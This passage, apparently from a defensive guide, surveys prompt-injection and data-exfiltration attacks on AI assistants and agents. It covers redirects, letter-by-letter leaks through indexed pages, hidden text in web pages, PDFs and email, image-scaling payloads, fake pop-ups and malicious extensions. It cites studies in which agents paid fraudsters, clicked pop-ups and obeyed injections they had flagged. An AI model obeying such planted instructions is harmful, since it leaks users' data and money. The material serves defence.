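Lan and colleagues found that a list of allowed domains stopped every attempted leak in 30 runs. Without a defence, all 30 succeeded, and with a warning added to the system prompt, 67% did. But they had chosen an attacker's domain that was clearly outside the list, and they acknowledge that a real attacker would try to go through a domain on it.

Attackers can use an open redirect to get a user's data past a check on a link's domain. Some legitimate sites have a page that forwards visitors to whatever address appears in its query. An attacker can write a link to that page with their own address and the user's data in the query. The link passes the check because its domain is trusted, and the trusted site then redirects the browser to the attacker's address. To prevent this, the application must check the address in each redirect before following it.

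Refusing to follow redirects would not have helped with the Teams service in EchoLeak, because that service made the onward request itself. Only one request was visible from Copilot's side, and it went to an approved domain. A year later, SearchLeak used a similar gap in Bing to get around the content security policy, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. Large companies run many services that fetch addresses on request, so approving all of a company's domains is riskier than it looks.

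Lan and colleagues also tried filters that inspect the address for suspicious content. None of the attacks got data past them, but these results are hard to rely on. One filter blocked any path containing the word "collect", which the test attack used in its path. Another looked for random-looking strings, and the model made no attempts while it was on. The researchers suggest that the model avoided such strings, but a filter that checks a request after the model has written it should not change how often the model tries. An attacker can also split a secret into short pieces that look harmless separately. When the researchers used four pieces, at least one request still reached their server in about 77% of runs, compared with 99% for a single request.

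Link rewriting changes where a click leads. In the HashJack tests, Chrome often turned a link in the assistant's answer into a Google search for the address. Edge left the link unchanged but asked the user to confirm before opening it. Simonovich found that rewriting reduced the effect but didn't remove it, because the user still saw the false text and could call a phone number in it.

Blocking automatic loads removes the leaks that need no click. Microsoft applied a content security policy to Bing Chat in May 2023 for this purpose, and developers can turn off link previews in the messages they post to Slack. The block has to apply before the browser starts loading anything, and SearchLeak exploited a timing flaw in how the page displayed Copilot's answer. Blocking images and previews doesn't restrict the agent's own browsing tool, and disabling that tool would leave the agent of little use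 for many tasks.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a check for automatic requests. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations or accounts, records addresses it finds on the public web. Before an agent loads an address on its own, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. The agent may load the address if it is there. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

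The reasoning is that an address someone else had already published is unlikely to contain this user's data. If a model adds a bank balance to an address, the result will almost certainly be new. The check also doesn't require judging whether a domain is reputable. OpenAI argues that strict domain lists cause so many false alarms that people learn to click through the warnings. The safeguard, which OpenAI calls Safe Url, also covers bookmarks in Atlas and searches in Deep Research. When it asks the user to confirm a request, it shows the information the request would send.

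Some data can still get out through addresses that are already public. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an attacker who has one indexed page for each letter and digit and gets the agent to visit them in the order that spells out the data. An eight-digit account number would take eight visits, or two if the attacker had 10,000 indexed pages, one for each group of four digits. Since *k* visits to a choice of *N* pages can carry up to *k* log₂ *N* bits, limiting the number of visits limits how much data can leak.

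Rehberger suggests storing responses for a few minutes or refusing to load the same address twice in a session. These measures would obstruct the version of the attack that uses one page per letter, but an attacker could publish a separate page for each digit in each position, which for an account number means only 80 pages. He also warns that a company may not apply a good mitigation everywhere. OpenAI's earlier version was missing from its macOS and iOS apps. Other companies have had trouble with this kind of rule too. In 2026 Willison linked to work by Ayush Paul, who had found a hole in the design of Claude's page-fetching tool, a design Willison had admired until then.

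A match in the index doesn't show that a page's content is safe to read. Anyone can publish a page of instructions and wait for a crawler to find it, and the owner of a harmless page can change it after the crawler's visit. OpenAI says the check does not make a page trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. A match also doesn't show that a billing page belongs to the supplier.

The check has the opposite weakness with private links, because it treats genuine ones as unverified. Suppliers often give each invoice its own unguessable address, which should never appear in a public index. According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT treats an address that the user entered in a message as safe for that session. This makes sense for preventing leaks, because the address existed before the assistant read anything private. But the assistant shouldn't trust the page just because the user entered its address,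 since the user may have pasted the link from an impostor's email.

### Opening the supplier's link

For the invoice, the application can follow these steps in order, so that it sends nothing until the address has passed the checks that don't require a request.

1. Take the address from the pasted block and keep it outside the prompt. Show the model the domain and the name "link 1". The model can then ask to open the link, but it can't add data to the address or read text hidden in it.

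2. Parse the address, and stop with an error if that fails. If it opens an AI assistant with a prompt filled in, don't follow it. Show the user the decoded prompt as text that somebody else wrote.

3. Compare the domain with the one in the company's record of approved suppliers. If they differ, or the record has no domain, show the user the domain and wait while they check with the supplier on a known telephone number.

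4. Confirm that the address is identical to the one in the paste. If so, it can't contain anything the assistant has read since, and its absence from a public index is no reason to block it. If the model has written or altered an address, load it only when that exact address is already public. Otherwise show the user the whole address and ask.

5. Request the page without the user's cookies or saved logins. Stop at every redirect and repeat the domain check before going on. If the page requires a login, ask the user to open it and download the invoice.

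6. Load only the text, with no images or previews, and check it for hidden content. Pass it to the model as untrusted content, even though the domain matched, because someone may have broken into the supplier's site.

7. Put any link on the page through the same steps, and set a low limit on how many the assistant may follow. An invoice rarely needs more than one or two, and the limit also restricts how much data the choice of links can carry.

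8. Treat the payment details on the page like those in a pasted message: take the account number only from the supplier record, and ask the user if the page gives a different one.

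## Web pages and documents: converting them without losing the signs of hidden text

A web page arrives as HTML, a file that contains the page's words and tags marking headings, tables, links and other parts. Developers use a companion language called CSS to set the colour, size and position of each part, or to hide it. An assistant that only needs the words usually gets them from a text extractor, a program that keeps the text and discards the tags and styling. This makes the input much shorter, but it also removes any sign of which words a visitor could have seen, so a hidden sentence on the supplier's billing page reaches the model in the same form as the invoice total.

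In a small test of this, described in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions planted in it. One was in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display, and another was in the alt text that describes an image to people who cannot see it. The other four were in a block that the styling hid, white text on a white background, an element one pixel in size, and a visible note to AI assistants. The extractor dropped the comment and the alt text but passed on the other four instructions as ordinary sentences. The model therefore received the £52 subscription price that a visitor would see and, a few lines later, a request to tell the user the subscription was free.

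Saxton's agents gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them. The result comes from one page on one home system, and he does not rely on it, because the next page will have different wording.

Applications can also give the model the page's HTML, a Markdown version that keeps headings and links, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, which is an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers. These forms don't all contain the same words. For example, the accessibility tree normally includes alt text but leaves out blocks that the page's styling sets not to display. Researchers at Perplexity and two universities note in *BrowseSafe++*, a test collection of web pages, that converting a page can remove or alter an injection (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Developers therefore need to test a defence on the form their model receives.

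### Hidden instructions on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how often websites contain such instructions. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They reviewed the 27,860 matches, some in groups and some individually, and confirmed 12,075 as injections. Many of the others came from tutorials, code samples or articles about prompt injection. The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, across 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

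Pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The researchers retrieved only matching pages from these services, so these cases help describe injections but not estimate how common they are.

Just over half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page and browsers don't show. Most of these used an invented header name, X-AI. Another 1,996 were in structured data, the machine-readable descriptions that websites provide for search engines. HTML comments contained 675, and metadata, such as the text for link previews, contained 221. About 70% of the injections were in these four places, none of which appear on the rendered page.

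The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, styling hid 2,703 of the instructions and left 236 visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that would not load. The most common method was low contrast between text and background (2,397 cases), followed by covering the text with another element and placing it outside the visible area. Many pages combined several methods. The contrast count may be too high because the researchers used a cut-off ratio of 4.5, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text, and most people can still read grey text just below it.

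An extractor that keeps only the text of page elements would remove the 70% that lies outside that text, without needing to recognise it. But it would let through most of the instructions hidden by styling, and discard the styling that shows they were hidden.

The largest category, with 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually through requests for random numbers or endless repetition. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. Some job advertisements, for example, contained instructions for any AI system writing an application to include a telltale phrase. A further 1,521 promoted a product, source or job candidate. Only 13, on ten hosts, were meant to extract secrets such as access keys. Some injections counted in more than one category.

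Site operators wrote about 81% of the Common Crawl injections themselves, so an application can't assume that a site's own text is free of instructions to AI systems. A hidden copyright notice meant for scrapers can spoil a summary even though the publisher isn't attacking the user.

Finding only 13 exfiltration attempts is weak evidence that theft is rare. The search relied on known, mostly English phrases, and the archive excludes private mail and most pages behind a login. The EchoLeak email, which read like instructions to a human, would probably have matched none of the phrases. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. They also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. Filtering for those templates would remove most of these cases but wouldn't stop an attacker who wrote new instructions.

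### How the form of the page affected models

The same researchers then tested whether these injections worked. They took 100 of them, each with its page, and asked 13 models to summarise the page in four different forms, for 5,200 runs.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the tags stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, including scripts and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
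| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues suggest that tags and styling help a model recognise that an instruction was hidden, whereas plain text makes it look like part of the article. But many runs on HTML and raw responses failed because the input was too long for the model. These failures lower the injection's success rate, even though a model that produces no summary hasn't resisted the injection.

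Small models were the most likely to obey, following the injection in 8% of plain-text runs, compared with 2.4–3.4% for the other groups. If the injection had also succeeded in 8% of the failed runs, the figures would rise to about 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for raw responses. That assumption is pessimistic, because most failures across the test came from medium-sized and large models. Both figures would still be below 3.9%, but much of the advantage would disappear. The snapshot is better evidence that structure helps, because it had the same 1.1% injection success rate as HTML with few failures.

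However, stripping the tags also removes headers and comments, so an injection placed in either would not have reached the model in the plain-text runs. The 3.9% may therefore understate how often models follow an injection that survives extraction.

In six cases, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. Chen and colleagues also found that some models could recognise an injection when asked to look for one, but followed it when carrying out a user's task. A warning in the assistant's answer doesn't show that the assistant ignored the text, so the application should act on the warning, for example by discarding the answer.

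A single summarisation task doesn't measure how an agent would behave. The models had no tools, and the researchers recorded only whether the injection changed the output, not whether it could have caused a payment later. An agent's system prompt and tool restrictions might make it safer, but working for longer and reading more pages might make it more vulnerable. The website owners had written most of these instructions for any scraper that visited, without testing them on a particular agent. When Chen and colleagues revised real injections using feedback from the target agent, the average success rate reached 79%.

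### Fraud sites and Google's trend

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two fraud campaigns that the security company found on live websites. One site posed as documentation for a Python library and used keywords to rise in search results. Hidden text and structured data on the page presented a $3 developer licence as the way to fix an error, and the structured data included a payment link. The hidden text was in the HTML but positioned far off the left edge of the screen. The site also accepted about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and then displayed a fake licence key. An agent working on a software problem could mistake the purchase for part of its task.

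Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox where no real money was used. Four models made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present the fake site as the official one. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page. These results support checking a supplier's domain against an existing record, as the invoice procedure does, instead of asking the model whether a page looks genuine.

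Zscaler, which sells protection against such sites, does not say how many times it ran each model. It also removed the agent's spending limit to measure the greatest possible exposure, though an ordinary limit might not have stopped a $3 payment. One of its directors told SC Media that the fraudsters may have chosen small sums to stay within such limits. Zscaler does not identify any agent that paid outside its tests. The fraudsters' wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so those payments may have come from earlier frauds.

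Google also searched Common Crawl and reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It first looked for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place, and then had people review the results. It did not give absolute numbers, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If Google counted pages, a few sites could account for much of the change, since Khodayari and colleagues found several instructions that one site had repeated on hundreds of pages.

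Most of what Google found appeared to come from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that in the same week in April, the security company Forcepoint described an injection containing full details of a PayPal transaction, written for agents that can make payments. The evidence suggests growing interest but doesn't show how often anyone loses money.

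### Comparing the rendered page with the extracted text

An application can look for hidden text by comparing the text it extracts from a page with the words a visitor sees, without judging whether the wording sounds hostile. The two should roughly match, and any extra words in the extracted text need an explanation.

The application first loads the page in an isolated browser, at an ordinary window size, and waits for its scripts to finish. Khodayari and colleagues allowed 30 seconds. An assistant with a user waiting would probably have to allow less time, and could miss late changes to the page. The application should take the text, the styling and an image of the page from the same load, because if it fetches the page twice, the server can send harmless text to one request and hostile text to the other. It also needs to remove invisible Unicode characters, as it does with pasted text.

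The faster way to find hidden text is to inspect its styling. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a proposed defence for browser agents, checks the browser's properties for each piece of text, such as its opacity and whether it is displayed. This method finds only the tricks that the developer has listed. The prototype concentrates on opacity and font size and doesn't calculate colour contrast, so it could miss white text on a white background.

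*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) directly compares a document's text with the words visible on the page. When a block of text resembles an instruction to a model, the tool takes an image of the block's area and runs optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images. It treats any words missing from the OCR result as hidden, so the test doesn't depend on how the attacker hid them. The tool found the hidden prompt in all 26 test documents that Murray built using a range of hiding methods in PDF and HTML. In an evaluation of 3,402 documents, its false-alarm rate was about 0.092%.

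That rate is low partly because, by default, the tool compares a block with the image only if the block resembles one of ten phrases, such as a request for a positive review. It would therefore skip a hidden line containing a new account number. An application that makes payments should compare all the text on the page, though this will cause more false alarms because OCR misreads small print and unusual fonts. OCR can also read text that people can't. The program Murray used could read off-white letters on a white background, so he blurred low-contrast areas before running it.

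How the application handles hidden text should depend on whether a visitor could reveal it. Websites often hide menus and payment terms until someone clicks to open them. If the terms are behind a "show details" button, the application can open the panel, confirm that they appear, and pass them on with a note of where they were. It can leave out text that no click or scroll reveals, but it should log a copy.

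Some hidden text should also trigger an alert. If the supplier's page shows an account ending in 0926 but hides another ending in 4471, the application should stop the payment and tell the user. The application should also check structured data against the visible page, and can leave out any price, payee or payment link that doesn't appear in both.

The text that remains should keep its structure, including which parts are headings, table cells, links or comments from visitors. This structure can also help software detect injections. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages when it read HTML, but 7.40% when it read Markdown versions of the same pages. HTML helped GPT-6 Astra much less, and it wrongly flagged 14–15% of harmless pages in either form. If only one page in many thousands contained an injection, false alarms at these rates would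 far outnumber real injections.

### What the comparison misses

Text for screen readers often causes false alarms. Developers add it to describe images and to name buttons that show only an icon. They often shrink it to one pixel or move it off the screen, which is how the fraudulent documentation site reported by Zscaler hid its payment instruction. A strict comparison would therefore penalise websites designed for accessibility. It could also prevent an agent from using a page if the agent needs a button's hidden name to find it.

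Keeping all of this text isn't safe either, because Khodayari and colleagues found injections in alt text. One compromise is to keep each description attached to its image or button and limit its length. "Download invoice" is a plausible name for a button, but a forty-word description of a company logo that includes instructions about payments should be flagged.

A server can also recognise an agent, perhaps from its network address or the way its browser behaves, and send it a different page from the harmless one a user would see at the same address. The rendered page and the extracted text will then match, because both come from the agent's version. Common Crawl wouldn't capture pages that a site reserves for particular agents, so the counts above can't be used to estimate how common this is. For an invoice, the application could also open the address in the user's own browser and compare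 the amount and account number. Comparing the full pages would be less useful, because advertisements and personal greetings change between visits.

The comparison does not protect against hostile text that is fully visible. Zscaler's documentation site, for example, offered the same fake licence to human developers. Visible text may also go unread, since a user who asks an agent to compare twenty suppliers probably won't look at all twenty pages. Text that passes the comparison should therefore still be treated as untrusted.

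### PDFs and email

A PDF describes where to draw characters on a page. Attackers can hide text in it by making letters white or tiny, drawing them with no fill or outline, placing them outside the page, or putting them on a switched-off layer. A font can also display one character while the file stores another, so the user sees different words from the ones the extractor outputs.

Programs differ in which hidden text they extract. Murray reports that pdftotext, a common extraction tool, left out switched-off layers and text outside the page's full area, but ChatGPT could read both. If a developer checks a PDF with pdftotext and then uploads the original file, the model may receive text that pdftotext left out. It is safer to extract the text once, compare it with an image of each page, and send only the checked version.

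Another option is to discard the stored text and use only what OCR reads from the page images. This removes most hidden text, but one misread digit in an account number could send money to the wrong account. A check that rejects all invisible characters would raise false alarms on searchable scans, which normally contain an invisible text layer over the scanned image so that people can select and copy the words. Comparing that layer with the image avoids these false alarms, because the words should match.

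Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five questions on the page and a sixth that was present only in the PDF's extractable text. Both noticed something strange about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway. This is a single demonstration with no success rate. Still, a filter for hostile phrases would miss an algebra problem, whereas comparing the extracted text with the rendered page would reveal the extra words.

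People have also used hidden text in documents to influence decisions. Murray found it in CVs, where most of the instructions were to recommend the candidate, and in academic papers, where it was meant to win favourable reviews. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) reports that other researchers have shown such text can change the scores a model gives to papers. Walsh (2026) reports in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that it has also appeared as white-on-white text in a US court filing.

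Email adds another possible mismatch, because many messages contain both an HTML version and a plain-text version. A mail program usually shows the HTML, but an assistant may read the plain text because it is easier to process. The sender can then show the user a polite reminder while giving the assistant different instructions. The application should use the version that the user's mail program displays and flag any important difference between the two. Hidden text alone is weaker evidence of an attack in email, since many newsletters hide a line at the top to control the inbox preview. The application also shouldn't load remote images for the comparison, because each request can reveal to the sender that the message has been opened.

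An attacker can email hostile instructions directly to a user, but has to wait for an agent to find a web page. Google lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as possible carriers, and Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may not require any direct input from the user. The application should therefore check each message before adding it to the index that the assistant searches, and store the result of the check with the message.

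A reply or forwarded message can contain text attributed to several people, and its sender can edit everything quoted in it. If a supplier's email includes an earlier note attributed to the user's manager approving a new account, the application should treat the note as the supplier's text unless it can find the original in the user's mailbox.

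## Text in images, screenshots and overlays

If the pop-up on the supplier's billing page is ordinary HTML, the checks on web pages apply to it. But it may instead be an image of a dialog box that includes the new account number. An agent that works from screenshots can read the number in either case, but a text extractor will miss it in the image.

### How a model reads a screen and clicks

The application takes a screenshot, usually shrinks it, and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model divides the picture into small patches, converts each into numbers of the same kind it uses for words, and processes the patches and words together. The application doesn't need to transcribe the text in the picture, so a filter that scans text for injections has no transcript to check.

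To click, the model writes an action with a pair of coordinates, such as (640, 410). If the screen is 2,560 pixels wide and the screenshot sent to the model is 1,280, the application doubles both numbers, clicks there and takes another screenshot. The application receives the location of the click but not which button or other item the model identified there.

Many web agents use more than an image of the page. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) describes agents that read a page through visual cues and the DOM (document object model), the browser's live record of the page's elements. Another design, Set-of-Mark, draws a numbered tag on each clickable item and adds the accessibility tree. When the model outputs a click on item 14, the application can look up what that item is.

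### Uploaded images and faint text

A user who uploads a photo of a paper invoice wants the assistant to read its text. If a line of small print tells the assistant to pay a different account, the assistant will read that too. OpenAI's Model Spec gives instructions in images no authority by default, but a filter that checks only the typed part of the message will miss that instruction.

A screenshot can also contain words that the user cannot see. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, writing for the competing browser maker Brave, reported this problem in Perplexity's Comet browser in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers*, if a site had placed nearly invisible text on the page, Comet extracted it with what appeared to be OCR and processed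 it as commands. Users had little reason to suspect anything, because they had looked at the page and chosen to capture it.

An application can often find faint text by inspecting the page's styling, but if the text is part of a photograph, such as one that a customer attached to a review, the application can detect it only from the pixels.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

An image can look harmless at full size but show readable instructions after an AI product shrinks it. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on Google's Gemini command-line tool, where such an image led to the theft of user data. The security company also lists Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark as affected. Open Source For You's *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher, Open Source Tool Exposing Data-Theft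 Prompts* traces the idea to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig.

When software shrinks an image from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, each new pixel replaces a block of 16 old ones. The simplest method copies one pixel and discards the other 15. An attacker who knows which pixel it copies can use those pixels to write a message and leave the rest looking like an ordinary photograph. Other common methods blend neighbouring pixels using fixed weights, which makes the attacker's calculation harder but still possible. Averaging the whole block equally makes a message much harder to hide, because a change large enough to affect the average will usually be visible in the original.

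SecurityWeek points out that someone working at a command line may never see the shrunken image before the model processes it. According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing the user what the model will receive. A later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the work to other conversions, including audio transformations and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots. Developers should therefore look for every step that makes the file the model receives differ from the one the user sees.

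### Overlays that imitate or cover a control

An overlay can imitate a dialog from the page, the browser or the operating system. It needs no hidden text, because the attacker wants the agent to read it and click. An overlay can also interfere with a real control, as in clickjacking, an older attack on people. A site places a transparent frame or button over something harmless, and a person who clicks the visible item activates the invisible one. Field Effect's *New attack method weaponizes privileged browser extensions* (2025) describes a variant by the researcher Marek Tóth that invisibly hijacks a user's interactions with browser extensions such as password managers.

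These attacks target people, but they can also mislead an agent that clicks by coordinates. For example, the screenshot shows a "View invoice" button, the model returns its position, and the click lands on an invisible control that approves a payment. A filter for hostile wording would not help, because all the text on the screen is harmless.

### Pop-up experiments on 2024 agents

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) tested whether agents would click pop-ups that an experienced person would ignore. They used 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 tasks on VisualWebArena's test websites. Whenever the screen had enough space, they added a pop-up with a short version of the user's request, an instruction to click at given coordinates or on a given tag, and an "OK" label. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

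On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet clicked it every time in the desktop test that used only screenshots. Across models and settings, the average share of tasks completed fell from about 35% to 18%. Clicks had no effect and opened no malicious page, so the experiment measured distraction, not theft or damage.

The wording of the pop-up mattered far more than its presence. Agents clicked blank pop-ups in less than 4% of steps. The main result assumed that the attacker knew the user's request. When the researchers had a model guess the request from the screen, the click rate fell from 93% to 54% for the screenshot agent and from 62% to 8% for the web agent. An attacker who buys an advertisement would usually have to guess, though one who places a pop-up on a billing page can safely assume that the visitor has come to pay a bill.

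Simple warnings did little to stop agents from clicking pop-ups. A line in the system prompt telling the agent to ignore pop-ups left the screenshot agent's click rate at 96%, slightly above the rate without it. A second line telling it to ignore instructions to click as well reduced the rate to 52%, but barely changed the result on websites. Labelling the pop-up as an advertisement lowered the screenshot agent's rate to 67%.

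Repeating the warning at every step worked better, but GPT-4 Turbo still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of tasks. After the researchers removed two words from the pop-up's instruction, that rose to 44%, although the agent clicked one in only about 10% of steps. The rate per task can be much higher than the rate per step because each step is another chance to make a mistake.

These models are now old, and one reason for the attack's success may no longer apply. When the pop-up's instruction was to click "here" rather than at given coordinates, the attack's success rate against the screenshot agent fell to 11%, apparently because the agent had trouble locating "here". Models that locate buttons more accurately may depend less on supplied coordinates, but they may also be better at clicking a pop-up that gives none.

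### VPI-Bench and later agents

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do when they encounter an attack, using 306 pages that imitate Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and a messaging service. The attacker's instructions were in pop-ups on the first three and in messages on the other two. These instructions told the agent to do things such as upload a private file or send a message. The user's own request was ordinary, for example to buy the cheapest pair of glasses.

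Some agents controlled a whole computer through Anthropic's computer-use framework, and others controlled only a browser. The table shows the share of test cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole computer | 4% | 12% | 0% | 51% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer | 32% | 37% | 17% | 46% | 37% |
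| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | 100% | 98% | 97% | 17% | 37% |
| GPT-5, browser only | 97% | 84% | 97% | 77% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser only | 79% | 75% | 83% | 70% | 42% |

Three language models judged each run by majority vote. Their verdicts on whether the agent had completed the task matched human labels 95% of the time.

The browser agents could also read the instructions in the HTML, so their results don't isolate the effect of images. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, attempted the attacker's task in every pop-up case. The results for the whole-computer agents are better evidence about screenshots. Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's training and extra defences for the lower rates, but the two groups of agents had different test cases, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

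As in the earlier study, a warning in the system prompt made no reliable difference, lowering the rate for some combinations of model and site and raising it for others. The user's own request mattered a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of email cases when the user wanted replies written, but in only 17% when the user wanted a summary. Writing replies already involved sending messages, so the attacker's request seemed to fit the task.

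The newest model in these tests was GPT-5, from August 2025. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that in August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge. These attacks suggest that newer browser agents are still vulnerable to hijacking, but they give little indication of how often a misleading image or overlay would succeed.

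### What malicious extensions can do

BragJack, an attack that the company Forever Security published in September 2026, hijacks browser assistants without drawing anything over the page. These assistants have a part inside the browser that can act and a model on the vendor's servers that directs it. The browser part accepts commands only from a trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), an extension with two common permissions could insert its own code into that page and issue commands as if it were the vendor.

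Forever Security demonstrated versions of the attack for Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. On Chrome, the extension could read local files and turn on the camera but could not control the agent. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* reports that on Comet, the researchers used a less protected test domain that the agent also trusted to make the agent summarise the account's last five emails and send the summary elsewhere.

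The researchers call this "prompt forcing". The consultancy Ankura (2026) notes that the model's safeguards do not treat the commands as untrusted, because they arrive through the trusted route. Checking screenshots would not help either. Browser makers have to verify which code is issuing commands, and companies can restrict which extensions their staff install. Ankura reports that the vendors have patched the flaws and that nobody has seen the attack used outside research. The attack also works only if the victim has already installed the malicious extension.

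Some browser extensions cover the page. Zargarov's *AiFrame* describes 30 fake AI assistants for Chrome with more than 260,000 users in total. One that she examined opened a full-screen frame over the current page and filled it from a remote server, so its operator could change the content after Google had reviewed the extension. The campaign targeted people, but if an agent took a screenshot while such a frame was open, the image would show the operator's content instead of the page.

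### Checking the image and the click

Checks should start with the exact image the model will receive, after any cropping, shrinking and compression. The application can resize the image using a method that averages whole blocks of pixels, and keep a copy. It should send the image at a size the model's provider won't shrink again, or the copy may not match what the model receives. For an upload, it can also show the user the resized version. The user can then see text that appears only after shrinking, but resizing doesn't identify the text as hostile, and faint words remain hard to see.

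Next, the application runs OCR on the image twice, first unchanged and then with the contrast raised. A person probably missed any words that appear only in the second result, but the model may have read them. A third pass with the low-contrast areas blurred, as in Murray's document checker, can help estimate what was hidden.

The application should label all words extracted from an image as image text, and record the page or upload that supplied the image and the words' position in it. The words can then go through the same filters as other text. As with pasted text, the application can trace an account number in a payment request back to its source, if the matching allows for a misread digit. A screenshot of several windows may mix the user's own notes with a stranger's web page. Unless the application knows where each window begins and ends, it should treat the whole screenshot as untrusted.

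OCR can miss handwriting, decorative lettering and a sentence split across several screenshots. Some attacks contain no words. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work that misled a model by adding calculated noise to a picture, though the noise took thousands of steps to prepare and transferred less well to closed commercial models. A label in the application's records doesn't prevent the model from following instructions in the image.

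The application can then compare the image with the page's structure. A real button has its own DOM entry with a name and a type, while a picture of a button is only part of an image. Words that appear on the screen but not in the DOM may also come from an extension or another program. But the structure is sometimes less trustworthy than the image. In *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents, the attacker bought advertising space and hid instructions in accessibility text and in invisible pop-up content. The agents could read these instructions in the accessibility tree, but a screenshot of the pages would have looked harmless.

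This comparison fails on a canvas, an area of a web page where a script draws the content. The DOM contains one entry for the canvas and usually none for the words or buttons drawn on it. Google Docs displays documents this way, so canvas text isn't suspicious in itself. With a remote desktop, the user's computer receives only video of another machine's screen, so there is no local structure to compare. Zhang and colleagues note that even for ordinary desktop programs, accessibility information is often poorly supported and slow to collect.

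Before clicking, the application can call the browser function elementFromPoint to find which element is on top at the chosen point. The function detects transparent buttons as well as visible ones. It skips any overlay that lets clicks pass through and returns the control underneath, which will receive the click. The result can therefore differ from what the screenshot shows, and if it does, the application has reason to stop.

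A hostile page can replace the function used in this check with one that returns false results, so the application should run the check through the browser's automation tools, outside the page's own scripts. If the point lies in a frame from another site, the function returns only the frame, and the application has to repeat the check inside it. The page can also move a button between the check and the click. Checking as late as possible reduces this risk, and having the browser check and click in a single operation would remove most of it.

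For a canvas, the test returns only the canvas, and for a remote desktop, it returns the window showing the other machine. Android has a related problem because an app with the right permission can draw over other apps. An app can have Android discard touches that arrive while another window covers it, which protects a payment button even if the agent has been fooled.

As a last check, the application can require the model to describe its target along with the click coordinates, then compare that description with the name, type and source of the element at those coordinates. This should catch a case that Zhang and colleagues found, in which an agent's written reasoning correctly described the "From" field on an airline's website but its click followed the coordinates in a pop-up. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the error.

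However, attackers name their own buttons, so a button called "Continue" may submit anything. The application should also check where a form sends its data. It should get the page's address from the browser, never from the screenshot, because a page can draw a convincing fake address bar. The real address bar can also be wrong. Ahmed (2026), in *EMBRACE Flaws in 5 AI Coding Tools Enable Code Execution*, reports flaws in AI coding tools that allowed address-bar spoofing, among other things.

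### The pop-up on the invoice

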